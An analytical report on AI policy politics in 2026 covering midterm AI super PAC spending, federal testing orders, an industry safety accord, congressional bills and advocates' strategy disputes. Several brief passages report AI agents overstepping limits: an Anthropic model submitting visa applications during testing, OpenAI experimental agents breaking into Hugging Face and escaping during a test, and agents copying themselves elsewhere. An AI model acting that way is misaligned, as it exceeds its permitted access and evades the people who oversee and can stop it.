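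Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million for him, and other groups that favored AI safeguards brought the total on his side to $19 million, according to Fortune (2026). One of those groups, Dream NYC, received money from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Outside spending totaled more than $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the year.

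Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, had said in November 2025 that Bores was serving the effective altruism movement. Donors with ties to the movement did help Bores. Transformer also reported that a government accountability group saw signs of potentially illegal coordination between his campaign and the super PAC Dream NYC. Super PACs must operate independently of candidates. But Bores had co-written the RAISE Act before Public First existed, so its money can't have bought his views. A legislator who wants safety rules for AI can attract donors who want the same thing. To support his claim, Vlasto would need an example of Bores changing a position to suit the donors or taking one he would otherwise have rejected.

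On June 23, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. No AI company had spent heavily to elect Lasher, and in his victory speech he told the companies on both sides, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He promised to protect children, jobs and the environment. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without electing an opponent of regulation.

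It is unclear whether Leading the Future's spending caused his defeat. His supporters outspent the group by more than two to one, so spending alone does not explain the result. The attacks may have lost him votes, but they also made him, a state assemblyman, nationally known and helped him raise money. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the result was neither a simple case of AI money working nor a sign that future candidates would be afraid to support AI safety.

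The race could deter other legislators or encourage them, because someone who sponsors an AI safety bill might face $8 million in attacks but might also get $19 million in support. A week after the primary, Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organizers, who had an interest in that explanation, credited a backlash against spending like Leading the Future's. If the backlash accounted for even half of that money, the attacks on Bores raised more for his allies than the $8 million his opponents spent on them.

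### The November results

Democrats won at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Friedman 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). In the November races that Gage lists, all the Democrats Public First backed won, and all but one of the Republicans it backed lost. The table lists the main seriously contested November races in which either network spent money, including during the primaries. The amounts come from Sataua, Transformer's records and, for North Carolina, White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

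| Race | Candidate | Network | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
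| Texas 35th | Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Public First | $1.5 million | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First | $960,000 | Lost |
| Texas 9th | Alexandra Mealer (R) | Public First | $905,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $263,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First | $599,000, all against his opponent | Won |
| Ohio 7th | Brian Poindexter (D) | Public First | $570,000 | Won |
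| Pennsylvania 7th | Bob Brooks (D) | Public First | $263,000 | Won |

Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would get 11 of these 12 results right. Knowing which network had supported each candidate would help much less. Public First did better than Leading the Future mainly because it supported more of the Democrats in close races.

### Why win rates say little

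Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported before November, 25 had won their primaries, two hadn't yet faced voters and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois, had lost, according to CNBC. A group can get a win rate this high by choosing candidates who were going to win anyway. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the group's first three winners, in Texas and North Carolina, were Republicans running in safe Republican seats.

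Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Fairshake could therefore advertise a success rate of about 92%. Giving to a certain winner may still earn a donor gratitude, or at least access, but it doesn't show that the donor can decide elections.

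The national swing distorts records in the other direction. Two newer groups that campaigned against candidates friendly to the AI industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, listed 11 targets between them, all of whom lost. Both lists included Jon Husted, the Republican who lost the Ohio Senate race, so the groups targeted ten people in total. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage, who reports the groups' record, warns that the effects of their money are hard to separate from those of the swing. The tenth candidate, Jimmy Gomez, is a California Democrat, and a swing to his own party is less able to explain his defeat.

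Voters were also angry about data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. They voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won a Republican-held Senate seat. According to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers.

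This anger probably helped candidates who favored AI regulation, but a person can oppose a data center because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without worrying about an AI catastrophe such as extinction. The two issues also divide politicians differently. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reports that *Newsweek* rated every member of Congress from one (AI skeptic) to five (AI booster). The ratings were mixed in both parties on most questions, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

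In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial influence on how they voted. Only 6% had named AI as one of their top two issues in the early summer, but the newer question combined AI with data centers and let people choose as many factors as they liked. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that even more voters cited government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. They work for an AI safety organization that would benefit from a stronger claim, but they call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

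### How much money there was

Published totals for AI money in the midterms range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things.

- **$50.7 million** is what the two networks spent on primaries alone, according to Sledge.
- **$72.3 million** is what all super PACs focused on AI had spent for or against candidates by November 6, in Gage's summary of Transformer's tracker.
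- **$79 million** is the equivalent figure from White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, for 68 House and Senate seats. The two trackers probably differ over which groups and payments to include. For Graham's race alone, published figures run from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.
- **More than $180 million** is what AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and nonprofits, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). It counts gifts rather than spending on candidates, so it includes money that the groups saved or used for other purposes.
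- **$250 million** includes cryptocurrency super PACs, which spent about $170 million of it.

The second total is the most useful for comparing the two sides. Groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million of it, and groups that wanted lighter ones spent $27.9 million. The $44.4 million includes spending by organizations such as Guardrails Alliance, which cares more about who controls AI than about catastrophe. Even so, advocates of regulation weren't outspent in these elections, though they often are when they face an industry. One reason is that part of the industry was funding them.

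### What the money changed

Nobody has shown that AI money decided a race for Congress. To test this, researchers would have to compare candidates who received the money with similar candidates who didn't. That would be difficult with about a dozen close races, especially since both networks picked their candidates deliberately. Voters may not have known what the advertisements were about. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries in March, advertisements and fliers from AI and cryptocurrency groups only occasionally alluded to those industries.

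There is better evidence that the campaign changed how the donors behaved. After the Bores race, Leading the Future mostly avoided close contests. It spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. A candidate in a close race might lose votes by accepting the AI industry's help, as Graham may have. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

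Leading the Future may have scared some legislators out of writing AI bills, though election results would not show this. But its threat is weaker now than in 2025. White argues that much of the power of such groups comes from politicians' fear of them, and the November losses gave politicians less to fear. The network says it is planning for several elections and that 2028 will be the real test.

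Public First will have allies in the new Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, won a House seat in San Francisco. Gage counts him among the network's winners, though Transformer's records show no spending on him by the network's Democratic arm, and he was already one of the best-known state legislators in the country.

Public First's Republican arm spent almost $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy of Utah, and by December she was the only Republican sponsor of any of the three main bills on frontier AI. The spending may have made her more willing to take that position, because she could expect help if the industry attacked her. Or Public First may have chosen her because she already agreed with it.

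## How much influence AI safety advocates have had on federal policy

By December 2026, no federal law required AI companies to have frontier models tested before release, although AI safety advocates had been asking for one since 2023. Companies were voluntarily letting the government examine some models, and members of Congress had written several bills that would make testing compulsory. Advocates did a lot to get testing onto the agenda, but the administration acted on testing in 2026 mainly because AI models had become alarmingly good at hacking.

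### A test of influence

A group has influenced a policy if it asked for the policy, the government adopted it, and the government probably wouldn't have done so otherwise. The last condition is the hardest to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without the group, but there can be indirect evidence. Influence is more likely if a measure matches the group's proposal on details that nobody else would have chosen, and less likely if officials acted just after an event unrelated to the group.

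Influence comes in degrees. Advocates have access when officials meet or hire them, and they shape the agenda when officials start debating their proposals. They get a binding result only when the law requires companies to follow a proposal. A lobbyist can meet a senator every week and never change a vote, so lists of meetings and hires are weak evidence of results.

AI safety advocates have also influenced federal policy by helping to defeat the ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove. This left California free to enforce its safety law, SB 53, so the most binding rules that advocates' work in Washington has protected are state rules.

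### Testing before release, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, advocates asked for independent assessments of frontier models, but Joe Biden's executive order instead required companies to report the results of their own tests. Some of the order's provisions would probably have been adopted without the advocates, because the leading companies had already made voluntary promises about safety. But the computing threshold for reporting and the attention to models that deceive people very likely came from the AI safety field. Donald Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

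AI safety advocates influenced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the federal office set up to test AI models. Biden might have created a testing office without them, since Britain was setting up its own at the same time. But few people outside the AI safety field knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities, so without the field's help the office would have started more slowly and might have looked for different dangers. Its 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, though.

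The Trump administration kept voluntary testing when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Officials who disliked the people behind such testing evidently still found it useful, at least for assessing hacking and weapons risks. But the administration did not require any company to hand over a model that year.

### The order of June 2026

That position began to change after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On June 2, Trump signed an order directing the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified way of identifying models with advanced hacking abilities. According to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order invited developers of such models to give the government up to 30 days of access before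 release. To protect critical infrastructure, the government would also help choose which organizations got early access, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a sharp break with the administration's earlier policy. The order changed the administration's attitude more than the law, because it also prohibited any mandatory license or approval, so a developer could decline the order's invitation and release its model the same day.

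In the Humans First letter, which Steve Bannon signed in May, advocates asked Trump to have the most powerful AI models examined and approved. Within weeks, Trump endorsed examination but ruled out compulsory approval. The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced him.

Mythos explains the order better than the Humans First letter does. The order's definition of a covered model depended on hacking ability, which Mythos had just demonstrated. Advocates writing their own order would surely have included biological weapons and loss of human control. Anthropic had also briefed senior officials on Mythos in April, before Humans First wrote its letter. The administration would probably have asked for early access to models like Mythos even without the letter.

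### Secret tests and a small office

Officials completed a framework for the tests in August but hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping some of the details secret makes sense, since a published list of hacking tests could help a developer train a model to pass them. But outsiders also couldn't tell what would happen if a model failed.

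CAISI was poorly equipped to do the work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the office lost a director within days of hiring him in April and lost his replacement a few months later. It stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives and no more than Congress allowed AISI in 2024. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, asked for the office to get more money.

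By October the administration had again renamed the US AI testing agency, this time as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of the agency's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

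Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff were already reporting informally to the White House. Critics worried that political appointees could change or bury findings that embarrassed the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the office more attention and money. Both could happen, and advocates who complained about the office's weakness in 2025 now have to worry that it would lose independence as it gained influence, although a small, independent office can also be ignored.

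### The September accord

On September 29, 15 days after calling the danger of AI a hoax, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Microsoft and Amazon did not. The commitment is a four-point plan centered on independent audits and strong internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump issued an executive order the same day, and JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

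Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow this up. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. None of the four came from the AI safety field, and Michael had been attacking effective altruism a few weeks earlier.

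The task force's first action was nevertheless one advocates might have requested. It told companies to report rogue behavior and correct it immediately, after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

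Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group adopted its charter on October 15, which gives it until mid-February to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Michael, the Pentagon's leading critic of effective altruism, is to build a system through which companies warn the government about breaches and hacks. Luke Muehlhauser, an effective altruist at Open Philanthropy, included incident reporting in a list of proposals in 2023. The idea is common and familiar from aviation, so Michael may never have seen the list, but he is adopting a policy the movement supports despite his contempt for it.

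The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate late reports, but its meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules. On December 3 the White House did publish dates for the promises in the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By December 31, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
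- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive an alarming report the following summer and release the model anyway. The pledge may change little at Anthropic, which had already offered outside evaluators "employee-like access", but it could matter more at a company that had never given outsiders access.

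Advocates had promoted outside audits for years, and SB 1047 would have required them in California from 2026. The accord therefore meets the first condition of the test and partly meets the second. On the third, Trump probably would not have invited six companies to sign a safety pledge if AI agents hadn't broken into other organizations' systems that summer. The break-ins created demand for a response, and advocates had helped make audits an obvious one to offer.

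### The bills in Congress

Five proposals cover most of what Congress was considering in early December.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation bill | Sens. Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Create an Energy Department program to test advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control | Introduced, not passed |
| "Kill switch" bill | Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a way to shut down powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown | Introduced, not passed |
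| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan (D); the July version also had Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Scott Franklin (R) | Have independent organizations evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones, without binding federal safety standards | Revised in November |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Require approval before an advanced model's release, after checks by independent organizations | New |
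| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Put government evaluators inside companies, set safety standards and let the Commerce secretary block a release | Discussion draft |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the oldest of these. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). That is a good reason to pass a law even if current officials are testing well, because their successors might stop.

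The FRONTIER Act changed the most. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July version set requirements based on a developer's size, including risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. Trahan's new version is stronger and lets a Commerce Department regulator stop a dangerous model. It no longer has formal Republican backing, though Trahan and Obernolte are still talking.

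Schiff's MONITOR Act would create the license that advocates sought in 2023. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. Trump's June order forbids compulsory approval, but a company that sells to the government may not feel free to release a model over officials' objections, particularly after what the Pentagon did to Anthropic. A license with published rules and a right of appeal could be fairer to companies than informal approval.

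The SAFE AI draft goes furthest, because government staff would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them. A rule about public release wouldn't have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were experimental. Even a rule about internal use might not have helped, because they escaped during a test.

The draft would also let the testing center require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain human oversight. Officials could use these powers to stop a company from fully automating its AI research. The draft would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. The Commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. By then, the models that worried its sponsors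 would be several generations old. The center would need far more than $10 million a year to keep staff inside every leading company.

*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned a separate kill switch bill in September. Unlike the other bills, it mostly addresses what happens after testing has failed. A shutdown order works well on a model that runs only in its developer's data center, but it would do little about copies of an open model or agents that had already copied themselves elsewhere.

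Republican leaders preferred something milder. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI was the most supportive of the related talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Those doubts were awkward for the safety groups because Thune had more power to schedule a vote than the sponsor of any other testing bill.

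### A Democratic Congress and a presidential veto

Congress seldom passes the AI bills it takes up. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and the House left for a six-week recess.

Democrats will control both chambers in January. Every bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends that month will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democratic committee chairs can then hold hearings on those bills and bring them up for votes, which Republican leaders mostly avoided.

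Passing a bill is harder. Democrats appear to have at least 54 Senate seats, if they lost none of their own in November, and would need about six Republicans to end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means roughly 13 Republican senators and, if Democrats hold the 258 House seats NBC projected, 32 House Republicans. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers said in September that they took the risks seriously, but voting to override a president of their own party would be much harder than saying so.

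Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, thought consensus on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable before early 2029, whoever controlled Congress. He may be too pessimistic about narrow measures. Democrats could attach a testing program to the annual defense bill, which Trump would find awkward to veto, especially if the program resembled the one his agencies were already running. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill, argued in December that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Trump is much less likely to sign a license like Schiff's into law.

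### Export controls on chips

Chip controls have been more successful than testing as binding policy. Advocates wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips partly to give American companies more time to make AI safe. They had some influence over the details under Biden, since RAND's analyses informed new controls in 2023, according to Jason Matheny.

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls on chip exports to China. In 2025 it restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, then lifted the restriction. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a stricter rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Companies now need a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. Chinese developers had been renting access to chips in other countries that they couldn't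 import.

In early December, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in hearings over claims that his company's chips had reached China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known about any diversion. Hashim and colleagues report that more hearings were coming and that the Senate Banking Committee was due to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on December 17.

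These controls easily meet the first two conditions, since advocates asked for them and they are legally binding. But many officials and lawmakers who have never worried about superintelligence also want to keep chips from the Chinese military. The H20 reversal in July 2025 also suggests that the advocates' arguments were not decisive, because those arguments had not changed since April. The balance had shifted between people who wanted to hold China back and people who wanted to sell to it. Advocates probably improved the design of some controls, but the country would have had controls without their efforts.

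### The FTC's inquiry

In 2026, the FTC used more legal force against AI companies than any other federal agency except the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. It sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, which companies can't ignore, though they can decline to join an accord. In October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received demands too.

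The agency is relying on its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which is consistent with Trump's claim in September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". But an agency that looks for deception can punish a company for breaking a safety promise and may be less able to act against one that never made one, which could encourage companies to promise less.

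The accord could also be less voluntary than it looks, because the FTC might treat a company's public claim to have an outside auditor and effective controls as deceptive if it turns out to be false. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, noted that Ferguson, who heads the FTC, also helps lead the task force, so he is well placed to notice false claims. Nobody has tested this theory in court.

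AI safety advocates deserve little credit for the inquiry. It began in the summer, when companies were disclosing break-ins, and it reportedly covers privacy as well as safety incidents. Anthropic, the company closest to the advocates, has said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

### What else changed policy

Incidents explain the timing of federal action in 2026 better than anything else. Advocates had been asking for testing continuously since 2023, so their requests alone can't explain why the administration acted in June and again in September. Mythos came just before the June action, and the break-ins came before the one in September. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" when they asked Senate leaders for a vote, and points out that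 Congress now does most of its bipartisan work after crises.

Warnings from inside AI companies also mattered. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who was running for the Senate in Michigan, said that Dario Amodei's essay had convinced him "we must slow down development". Legislators might have ignored the same warning from a nonprofit. But advocates had spent years persuading people at AI companies to take the danger seriously, so these warnings weren't independent of their work. If advocates helped shape Amodei's views and his essay changed Rogers's mind, they deserve some credit that lobbying records wouldn't show.

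Public opinion probably mattered less to the timing, because majorities already favored slower development and more regulation before the incidents. But it made acting after the incidents safer for politicians, since few voters would punish them for supporting tests. The midterms also gave politicians a reason to show voters they were acting.

Competition with China has led officials both to oppose AI safety measures and to support them. Johnson rejected a moratorium, saying the country would "lose our edge to China", and Trump has made the same argument against almost every restriction. But the rivalry also gave officials a reason to control chips and to learn quickly what a model like Mythos could do to American networks. Advocates have had much more success with proposals that served both safety and competition with China than with those where the two seemed to conflict.

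### Under Biden, in 2025 and in late 2026

AI safety advocates had their best access under Biden. People from the field worked in the White House, federal agencies and congressional offices, and some helped write the policy they wanted. Advocates also got their only binding federal rule on frontier models, a requirement to report tests. The rule was modest and ended when Biden left office.

AI safety advocates lost most of their access in Washington in 2025. They kept some influence over the agenda, since the administration's AI Action Plan backed evaluations and research on controlling AI, but they did not get the federal government to impose new duties on AI companies. Their main achievement that year was defensive, and they shared it with governors, child safety groups and Steve Bannon.

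Advocates' influence in late 2026 is harder to classify. The administration attacked effective altruism by name while asking companies for audits, incident reports and early access to models. In Congress, advocates had more influence over the agenda than ever. The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for help in slowing automated AI development, and about four months later the SAFE AI draft included a power to slow it. The company employees who signed the letter, and the chief executives who later agreed, probably impressed legislators more than the nonprofits behind it did. Still, a proposal to limit how fast AI improves would have had almost no sponsors in 2023.

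Members of the movement seem to have lost jobs and meetings in the executive branch because of its bad reputation. It is less clear that this reputation prevented a law requiring AI testing. Vance, Johnson and Trump opposed compulsory rules even when Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who do not belong to the movement, also wanted a slowdown. A more popular group of advocates would still have faced a president who opposed regulation and could veto a bill.

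## The dispute among AI safety advocates over party politics

Since Donald Trump won the 2024 election, AI safety advocates have disagreed about how to deal with a government that distrusts them. Some want to concentrate on national security, where Republicans often agree with them, or to stay out of party politics. Others want to ally with populists, oppose Trump openly or break with effective altruism. The administration has acted mostly where safety and national security overlap, but Anthropic's support for chip controls and its work for the military didn't protect it from attack.

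### Appealing to Republican goals

In November 2024, contributors to the EA Forum advised AI safety groups to start emphasizing the goals they shared with the incoming administration. Republicans had mostly complained about bias and censorship in Biden's AI policy and had few detailed proposals of their own, so they might be open to stopping chip smuggling to China, protecting AI companies' secrets and keeping AI from helping people make biological weapons. The contributors saw little hope for treaties solely about AI safety, because these would restrain American companies most and bring the United States no immediate benefit.

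Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, warned in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (2025) that "transparent political opportunism" can hurt AI policy's standing with both parties. If a group talked about discrimination while Biden was president and then about the Chinese military under Trump, a congressional aide who heard both would have reason to doubt that it cares about either issue.

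Talking about China can also backfire, because an official who thinks AI will decide the US-China contest may want American companies to hurry. One forum commenter wanted effective altruists to press Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky to stop promoting an "entente" and to cut ties with security contractors such as Palantir. The commenter feared such partnerships would speed up the race and could help a future American dictatorship. Another replied that cutting ties with Palantir would hardly delay advanced AI, and that a Chinese victory could be very bad too.

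The contributors had also hoped that Elon Musk might make the administration friendlier to AI safety. X-Risk Daily (2026), a news digest, reported that Trump canceled an order on AI safety on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks intervened. The order would have invited companies to give the government up to 90 days to test their models, but the version Trump signed on June 2 allowed only up to 30. If the report is right, Musk helped weaken the kind of policy his admirers had expected him to promote, though he supported a slower pace in September.

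The table compares the contributors' other expectations with what happened.

| Expected in November 2024 | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revoking Biden's order would dismantle AISI | The administration renamed it and kept its voluntary tests |
| Treaties devoted to AI safety would fail | The United States refused to sign even a general declaration in Paris |
| Chip controls would continue and grow stricter | The administration tightened them, loosened them and tightened them again |
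| The Pentagon could become an important ally | It labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, though one of its agencies used Mythos |
| A sudden event could make new measures possible | The testing order followed Mythos, and the accord on audits followed the break-ins |

The contributors were better at predicting which policies officials would adopt than at predicting who their allies would be. Officials adopted ideas promoted by people they despised.

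### Staying out of party politics

Many advocates would rather give technical advice to whoever holds office. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), defended this "expert advocacy", by which he meant good research, close contact with policymakers and reasonable negotiation. Its main advantage is credibility with officials who would never listen to a protester.

A commenter on LessWrong thought this approach had already failed. According to the commenter, advocates had kept their political sympathies to themselves and taken technocratic proposals to the people in power, but Republicans turned against the proposals because Biden adopted some of them.

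An advocate from the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for safety laws, argued instead that safety advocates should have insisted on legislation with sponsors from both parties rather than supporting Biden's executive order. The advocate said that the order couldn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, so they still needed Congress, and that bypassing Congress had made its support harder to win. In 2025, the advocate found Republican staff who were willing to reduce catastrophic risks but were waiting to learn Trump's position.

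That July, the AI Action Plan supported this account of Republicans by endorsing research on controlling AI. But bipartisan sponsorship hasn't been enough to pass a law. Congress hasn't passed Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, and the FRONTIER Act lost its formal Republican backing when Lori Trahan strengthened it.

Staying neutral may not prevent attacks either. Mike Levine argued in an EA Forum comment that opponents attack effective altruism because they think it helps them win, and would do so even if the movement sought no power. His example was the campaign against Alex Bores, which used money from Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale to accuse Bores of being too close to Palantir. Levine also rejected the idea that advocates started the conflict by asking for regulation, because he thought it assumes that an industry without oversight is the natural state of affairs.

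In *The Devil You Know* (October 2025), Leicht argued that the opponents chose this target because it was safer to pick enemies outside Trump's coalition. If Sacks had dismissed worries about jobs and mental health as scornfully as he dismissed catastrophic risk, he would have had to fight powerful Republicans. This fits the administration's decision a year later to vilify effective altruism rather than Steve Bannon, who had called for mandatory approval of powerful models. If Leicht is right, Republican allies would protect advocates better than a reputation for neutrality would.

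### Joining forces with populists

That is one reason to build a broader coalition. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that the field's habit of working behind the scenes left a vacuum, which industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalized individuals filled. The early secrecy was sensible, because advocates feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on its dangers did help inspire the founding of OpenAI.

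Some advocates want a mass movement. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026), a post on the EA Forum, said there was "no more time or use for appeasement". It suggested that people weren't marching in the streets yet because ChatGPT was less than four years old and nothing terrible had happened.

*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* (2026) says that "ideological discomfort is essential for a broad coalition". It cites Alexei Navalny, who worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin, and a conservative president who passed the Civil Rights Act because a movement demanded it. These are poor examples. Critics used Navalny's nationalist connections against him for years, and he didn't remove Putin. Lyndon Johnson, who signed the 1964 act, was a liberal Democrat. The defeat of the ban on state AI laws is much better evidence that unlikely allies can win,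 at least when they only have to block something.

A reader commenting at Transformer argued that a purely left-wing movement wouldn't influence a right-wing administration. The reader said advocates should avoid adding AI to a long list of progressive causes and should describe its dangers in conservatives' own terms, for example as a future in which people live on government payments and can't improve their lives through work.

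Leicht opposed building any popular movement, partly because a movement needs a simple, lasting demand, as the Brexit campaign had, and AI safety policy keeps changing. If advocates had organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4, their demand would already be obsolete. Supporters also need to see progress. Campaigners for safer roads can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but AI safety campaigners cannot observe whether the risk of extinction is falling.

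He may have exaggerated how fast the demands change, since advocates were asking for tests, audits and incident reports in 2023 and still are. But he also warned that companies might keep their most advanced models for internal use, which would look like a victory and could make things worse. The break-in at Hugging Face, by agents OpenAI hadn't released, supports that warning.

He also expected other causes to take over the movement. People would join because of jobs, the environment or dislike of large companies, and politicians could satisfy them with laws that did little about dangerous models. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among Hollywood writers on strike over AI, residents protesting a data center and researchers writing about the singularity. The midterms increased this worry. Anger about data centers helped candidates who favored AI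 regulation, but a law that lowers electricity bills for people living near data centers doesn't make models safer.

Leicht was most clearly right about "astroturfing". He thought the Senate had rejected the ban on state AI laws partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine. He predicted that if donors were known to be building a movement, its opponents could dismiss even the people who would have objected anyway. Within months Sacks denounced a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and in 2026 Trump's allies said much the same about Humans First.

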